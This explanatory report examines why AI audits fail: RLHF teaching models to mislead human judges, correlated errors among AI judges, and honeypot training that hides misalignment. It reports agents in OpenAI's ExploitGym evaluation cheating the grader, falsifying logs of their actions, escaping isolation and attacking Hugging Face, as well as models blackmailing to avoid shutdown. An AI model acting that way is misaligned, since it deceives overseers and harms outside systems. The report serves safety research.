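In the warmth experiment, known answers revealed the errors. Many developers rely on human judgement instead, and an earlier experiment asked whether training on human preferences makes people worse judges of the result. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

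In the reading task, each question came with a long passage and two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, each problem had 34 tests on average. They rewarded the model for passing the two simplest, because they had found that people judged a program by writing two or three simple tests.

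Human evaluators carried out the audit. They had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in answers that people approved, in points | Share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
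| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate, but only the answer key and the full set of tests showed this. In the first of these settings, people ended up misjudging 58.5% of answers, which is worse than guessing. People checking programs didn't make less effort with the trained model, since they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs could pass every test that a person wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model also wrote less readable code, which made people rely more on tests.

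The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to its first few hundred words. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model, which received none of the story, couldn't have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. As a result, the trained model could increase its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively.

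Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy but not all of the original result.

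This was only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges. The fault was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues replied there that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had also deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real raters don't have time to check a long source.

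The evidence still shows that training can teach persuasion when the reward is computed without access to the facts. It is stronger for programming tasks than for reading tasks, and it doesn't show how often ordinary preference training has this effect. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar result with a different method. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading also became more common on a test about recommending products.

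### A grader that checked only the submitted answer

Human judges at least see the argument for an answer, while an automatic grader may receive only the answer. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the cybersecurity skills of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent (a model that acts through software tools) had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and submit a secret string, the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's own research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

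The published version of ExploitGym checks whether the flag is correct and whether the agent used the intended flaw to get it. OpenAI's internal version left out the second check. Many agents had found ways to produce correct flags without solving the task, and the grader couldn't distinguish these from flags obtained by solving it, so anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken cheating for skill.

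Training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case OpenAI found afterwards, an agent tasked with recreating a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. Complex attempts to cheat became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the incident. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to cheat in the evaluation. This could happen even if the training reward and the evaluation's grader shared no code, because both could give full credit for a result without checking how the agent had reached it.

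But the missing check doesn't explain the intrusion itself. The agents had read about ExploitGym online and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would examine their methods. Some therefore kept working for days after they had a correct flag, looking for a way to make it seem legitimate, although this didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident, whereas Wijk and colleagues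 think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. They concentrated on one week and didn't cover the earlier problems in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

Many of the tasks also gave the agents no honest way to succeed. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this as a problem of incentives. In simplified form, let V be the credit for passing and p the chance that the grader catches a violation. On an impossible task, stopping earns 0. If the agent loses nothing by cheating, it earns (1 − p)V on average, which is more than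 0 unless detection is certain.

A stricter grader raises p, but cheating still has an expected score at least as high as stopping. The developer can make stopping the better choice by giving it credit worth more than (1 − p)V. A penalty F on top of the lost credit also works if pF exceeds (1 − p)V. Both conditions assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to score best, which training may not guarantee.

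Stricter checking can also encourage concealment. In Gans and Holden's model, more auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide more, and the audit can catch a smaller share of them. Agents did something similar in July in response to an imaginary audit. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful, small-scale falsification. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people. A grader that relied on those records would have needed some protection against falsification.

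OpenAI found the intrusion through a security alert, not through the scores. The alert flagged unusual activity involving login credentials on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected it to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. Earlier warnings had not led anyone to stop the evaluation for good. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation could continue.

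### Stable accuracy and shrinking variety

An audit can also miss a decline that no single answer shows. A recommender may make reasonable suggestions every time but keep repeating the same few. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system that had learned a narrow pattern that reliably won users' attention. Its predictive accuracy metrics stayed healthy and its click rate was flat, but users looked at fewer items per session and gave up scrolling more often. The problem became obvious after one or two weeks, when someone counted the different creators in each session and measured how varied the content was.

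Pandey gives no detailed figures for this system. The figures Bajaj cites, with accuracy flat at 0.86 to 0.88 and a roughly 6.5-fold fall in diversity, come from a simulation, not a deployed product. Pandey generated five weekly batches of 100 outputs. The first two drew on 20 categories of content, the next two on 8 and the last on 3. Pandey deliberately kept accuracy nearly constant to represent what happens when a company measures it one request at a time.

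The diversity score is the number of categories that appear divided by the number of outputs, so its fall from 20/100 to 3/100 follows directly from the category counts Pandey put in. The worked example is clear and useful, but it doesn't show how often real systems lose variety without losing accuracy.

The same simulation shows that a measure of the right quality can still fail. Pandey also tracked entropy, which is high when outputs are spread evenly over many categories and low when they are concentrated in a few. The reported score barely changed between the week with 20 categories (0.979) and the week with 8 (0.973). To get a score between 0 and 1, Pandey divided entropy by its highest possible value for the categories still in use, and that maximum shrinks as categories disappear. If Pandey had used the maximum for the original 20 categories throughout, the score for 8 categories would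 have been at most 0.69, and the final week's would have been about 0.32.

### What one extra measure would have caught

A count of categories would have been enough in Pandey's simulation. A developer could have used any of several existing tests on the warm models, though the size of the test matters. On Disinfo's 125 questions, a 5.4-point rise is about seven more wrong answers, which someone testing a single model might attribute to chance. Questions that include a user's mistaken belief would have given a clearer signal.

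The same kind of question might well have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. In Bajaj's terms, the offline tests' blindness was incidental, since a usable check was possible. But agreement with factual mistakes was only one likely symptom. A model can fuel someone's anger or encourage a rash decision without stating anything false, and a test built from trivia and medical questions would not measure that. OpenAI would also have had to give the result more weight than the A/B test, which it did not do with the expert testers' doubts.

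Wen and colleagues had an answer key as their extra measure because they chose tasks with known answers. Developers often ask for human judgements on tasks that have no key. They could still have experts check a small sample of answers without a time limit, which would cost far more per answer but would not reward a convincing argument for a wrong one.

A single added check is least likely to have helped in the Hugging Face incident. Checking how agents obtained their flags would have made the scores accurate, but it would not have stopped agents that already expected such a check. Tracking attempts to cheat during training might have given an earlier warning, since OpenAI found the upward trend when it looked back. But by then it had improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation about which behaviour to look for. The 27 June alert required no such hindsight, and staff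 had correctly traced it to the agents before letting the evaluation continue.

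## Why several AI judges can make the same mistake

A developer who doesn't trust one grader can add several more and take a majority vote. If each grader is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a large enough panel is almost always right. But AI judges' mistakes aren't independent. Software engineers found the same problem forty years ago in programs that people had written separately.

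### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. Supporters assumed that versions written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

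Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

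Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment and a recent successor, puts the expected number of such inputs at about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

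About half of the faults involved two or more versions. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result when the computer rounds. The shared faults turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. They thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that testing might remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. They warned that their result came from one short program and didn't mean the method was useless.

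*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. It tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

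Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes mistakes that only one member makes. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times. Voting made almost no difference there because most of the group made the same mistake.

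### How alike language models' mistakes are

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text and undergo similar training, so their mistakes may overlap too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

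Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs of models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, because a tempting wrong option can attract two models that have nothing else in common. The cause of the agreement matters less to an auditor than the agreement itself, since a judge that picks the same wrong option won't flag the mistake.

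Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that high accuracy would not inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their successes are unrelated. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement, c_exp, is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Then c_exp = 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If they agree on 80% of the questions, κ = (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A κ of zero would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models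 do.

By both measures, better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after adjusting for shared developers and, where the data allowed, for architecture and size. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the proportion that is shared rises.

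When one model marks another, this similarity distorts the marks. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's own answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of weaker models that shared its errors and penalised better models for being right where it was wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Judges also favoured unrelated models that were similar to them. After adjustment for accuracy, each judge's marks still rose with similarity (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

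Both of these papers studied models that are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested much newer language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and compared them with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Despite this difference in design, when Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. For Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier of this kind, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

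Some of these errors may be differences in standards. Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters on six of the seven sets of tasks with graded scales, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. An auditor who wants to know what people would think of an answer still gets the wrong result from all the judges.

### The effective number of judges

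How much an extra judge adds depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose that each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ. The variance of the panel's average error is

(1/k²)[kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges,

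n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent judges when φ = 0, and to a single judge when φ = 1, whatever its size. For values in between, the equivalent number of independent judges, n, approaches 1/φ as the panel grows, so adding judges can't raise n above that limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The main task was natural language inference: given two sentences, the judge decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Each judge's record was a list of ones for wrong answers and zeros for right ones, and the average correlation between two such lists was 0.391. So

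n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

The first five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes, and no panel with this correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

To see how much harm the overlap does, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation also accounted for how much people had disagreed about each item, so that items everyone found hard would not count as evidence of shared mistakes.

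| Task | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

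The shortfall was therefore 22 percentage points on the main task and about 7 on RewardBench, the task closest to what an AI judge does in training. On three of the four tasks, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel, although a developer would need the correct answers to identify that judge.

Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. On the 319 main-task items where they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

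More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, and the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. A third method, which used both the correct answers and the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

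On the main task, at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 items. Someone who always knew which judge to believe could therefore have reached 94.9% accuracy, but the votes gave too little indication of which judge was right.

Making the judges reason before they voted raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

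These tasks are an imperfect guide to safety audits. Many of the inference items are ambiguous, so the most common human label may be a preference rather than the truth, though the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Judging a long conversation or a piece of code is also very different from choosing between two or three labels, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ there.

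Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favours people because the correct labels came from the same group. The estimate also uses simulated, interchangeable voters instead of following real ones from item to item.

A panel can outperform all its members even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed each judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more independent information than a new prompt did. In Kohli's panel the gap was much smaller, with correlations of 0.44 within families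 and 0.39 between them.

The effective number can also understate how often all the judges are wrong together, because it depends only on correlations between pairs of judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and measured how often all of them were wrong on the same question. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. If every model is wrong on a question, no rule for choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

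### When two judges accept the same false claim

Many audits use only two judges. One model checks another, and a person looks at the cases where they disagree. The dangerous cases are then the ones where both models accept something false, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls false agreement.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each judge wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The covariance of the two errors is the probability that both occur minus p₁p₂. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). So the probability that both judges accept a false claim is

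FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

It can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two judges can't both accept more false claims than the better judge accepts. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the square root is 0.065, which gives:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better judge's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
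| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

A modest correlation therefore makes false agreement five times as common. At the maximum correlation, the weaker judge accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so adding the weaker judge catches no more false claims.

The formula also shows that a more independent judge can be a worse choice if it errs more often. If the developer replaces the judge that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 20% of the time, false agreement rises from 2.5% to 2.7%, even if the correlation with the remaining judge falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If the replacement instead errs 5% of the time and the correlation stays at 0.3, false agreement falls to 1.7%.

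Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, on five sets of true and false claims. They read the models' answers and also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. The probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment that made both say "true" equally often. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, with p₁p₂ falling from 9.3% for the answers to 5.4% for the probes. The part due to correlation only fell from 4.0% to 3.7%.

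They then compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe. With the first, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The mixed pairs were at a disadvantage because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

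This comparison of families used probes, and the written verdicts of AI judges may behave somewhat differently. It also used claims from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing.

An auditor can find some cases where two judges agree on something false without knowing which claims are true. The auditor shows both judges pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake.

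In an example from the paper, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs of claims. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true claim, and the test finds these errors. In the other 4, both judges reject the true claim, which is consistent with accepting the false one, so the test can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. For three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false in the typical pair of models, but the test could guarantee only 2% to 11%.

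### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Judges used in training usually score answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that developers can't use disagreement between judges to find scoring errors that all the judges share.

They describe each judge's score for an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality q, an offset for how lenient the judge is on that question, and an error e that depends on the answer. In the simplest version, e has a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is specific to each judge. Suppose four AI judges mark explanations by the tutoring model from the earlier examples. If all four overrate long explanations, that error belongs to c, while if one of them marks down bullet points, that error belongs to u.

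With J judges whose individual errors are independent of one another and of c, the average score has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the individual part towards zero and leaves the shared part untouched. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average, has an expected value of

((J − 1)/J) × Var(u),

as long as the judges are equally lenient. The shared part has vanished, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them.

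A panel can therefore look reassuring when it is at its worst. Take two panels of four judges, with invented variances:

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Varied judges | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The varied judges disagree ten times as much, but their average is more accurate.

Even with more sophisticated statistics, an auditor can't tell from the scores alone how much of a score reflects true quality and how much reflects an error the judges share. Suppose that all four judges score a long explanation at about 8 out of 10. It may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has added 3 points for length. The scores are the same in both cases. More generally, if h is any quantity that depends on the answer and averages zero across the possible answers, adding h to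 the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. To distinguish such cases, the auditor needs either an assumption about how the errors behave or an anchor, meaning evidence of true quality from outside the panel.

### Searching among many answers

A shared error does more damage when a developer uses the panel to choose among answers, because the choice favours answers that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-n selection among K answers, with the panel's average score in place of a single proxy's. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any general leniency, the expected amount by which the panel overrates its choice is then at most

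√(2v log K).

The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that. Leniency doesn't affect this loss, since it raises the scores of all answers to the same question equally.

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers, K, and only doubles when K goes from 10 to 10,000. But adding judges also lowers it slowly, because they can reduce v only as far as the variance they share. If, for illustration, scores had the same correlation as the votes in Kohli's panel and the errors were normal, nine judges would lower the bound by 32% compared with one judge, and an unlimited number would lower it by 37%. If the developer then increased K from 10 to 100, the bound for nine judges would rise almost to where it was for one judge with 10 answers.

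These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller. The proof also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors still meet the same conditions. Continuing to train a model against the same judges may violate those conditions, since the model can learn to produce the answers they overrate.

Afrin and Shihab tried the selection on school mathematics problems, with five judge models and a small language model that wrote 32 answers to each problem. The panel's average picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did. On another 27%, it picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available. None of the five other rules they tried, including taking the lowest score and weighting judges by their covariances, was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers. Only 3% of the small model's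 answers were correct and there were 120 test problems, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the rules.

### Panels of reward models

Before this theory existed, developers had tried using panels to counter reward overoptimisation, where true quality falls as a model keeps raising its reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several proxy reward models instead of one. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), one method used the lowest score as the reward, and another lowered the reward when the scores varied widely. Both methods make it harder for a model to gain reward from a mistake that only one reward model makes.

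*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the earlier finding that panels of reward models help. It tested two kinds of panel. In one, the reward models started from different random points before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the other, the models shared their pretraining and differed only in the random choices made during later fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the panels with separate pretraining did best. But some reward hacking persisted with every panel, because all of its members made similar errors.

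Afrin and Shihab split the error into shared and individual parts, which explains this pattern. Pretraining the panel members separately probably turns some of the shared error into individual error, which a panel can reduce. When every member overrates the same answer, the lowest score is also too high, and the scores vary too little to trigger a penalty. The 2025 paper adds that panels can't remove the problem without more information about answers unlike those in the training data, the kind that strong optimisation tends to find.

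### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

An anchor can supply such information, but anchors have errors too. Suppose an auditor has a careful outside rating of each answer, equal to the true quality plus an error η₁. Leaving leniency aside, the panel's average score minus this rating is ē − η₁, where ē is the panel's average error. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the difference is

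Var(ē) + Var(η₁).

The auditor would overestimate the panel's error, and the excess would look exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

Afrin and Shihab's correction uses a second anchor, with error η₂. For each answer, the auditor subtracts each anchor from the panel's score and multiplies the two differences. With errors that average zero, the mean of these products is

Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

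If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, the last three terms are zero and only Var(ē) remains. In the simple model with equally lenient judges, the auditor can then find the shared variance, Var(c), by subtracting the individual part, Var(u)/J, from Var(ē). The individual part equals the disagreement divided by J − 1. For the similar judges in the table above, the shared variance is 1.05 − 0.15/3 = 1.

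The result is an average over many answers, so the auditor can learn from it how large the shared error typically is, but not which answers the panel has overrated.

The independence conditions are hard to meet. If both anchors make exactly the same errors as the panel, all the differences are zero and the method detects no error. Two more language models would be poor anchors if they favor long answers as much as the judges do. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge kept out of the panel.

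In simulations with independent anchors, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625, however noisy the anchors were. Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn the estimate into a guaranteed limit on the selection error, using real data from mathematics problems, where one anchor was an exact check of the answer. The limit held, but only because it was too loose to exclude anything. With 80 problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

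Open-ended questions have no exact check, so both anchors would have to be people or models. Afrin and Shihab compared two judge models from different families that they had kept out of the panel. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other.

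## Checks that resemble the training or have been used in it

An audit with flawless judges can still mislead if its test cases resemble the model's training cases, as in the earlier example of the tutoring model. An audit also loses value when the developer uses its verdicts to change the model, because training can teach a model to stop setting off a detector without making it safer.

### Training on near-copies of a test

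In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas for AI agents. In one, an agent learns from a company's emails that the company will soon shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes tried to blackmail people in such situations. A test like this is a honeypot, meaning that it gives the agent an opportunity to serve its goal by doing something harmful.

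*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which can't have learned about the test in pretraining because Anthropic hadn't yet published the dilemmas. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

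The team first tried training on scenarios like the honeypots. Claude wrote tens of thousands with the same structure, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, its reward model for human preferences, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations. If so, it would also have been poor at auditing that behaviour.

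The next version changed the reasons that the assistant gave. The team generated the transcripts with added prompt instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and work openly within established rules, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts still resisted the temptation but was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. This version worked much better (see the middle rows of the table).

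| What Sonnet 4 learned from | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the honeypots almost eliminated misalignment on the honeypots, but didn't reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

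Suppose an agent misbehaves in 22% of all dilemmas before training, and 5% of the dilemmas it meets in real use (an invented share) resemble the honeypots. If training cuts the rate to 1% on those and changes nothing on the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 22%, or about 21%. An audit using the honeypots would show a 22-fold improvement, even though the agent's behaviour in real use had hardly changed.

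Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Of these, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4.

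### Training on reasons

In the last row of the table, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and asks for advice. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. These conversations involve no autonomous action, but training on them reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots by the same amount as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The model trained on them also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of both models trained on imitation honeypots.

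Unfamiliar cases were not enough on their own. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the team skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate on the honeypots was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. When they skipped an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

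Anthropic also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety exercises. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories matter. They had included many examples of characters setting boundaries and staying calm, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

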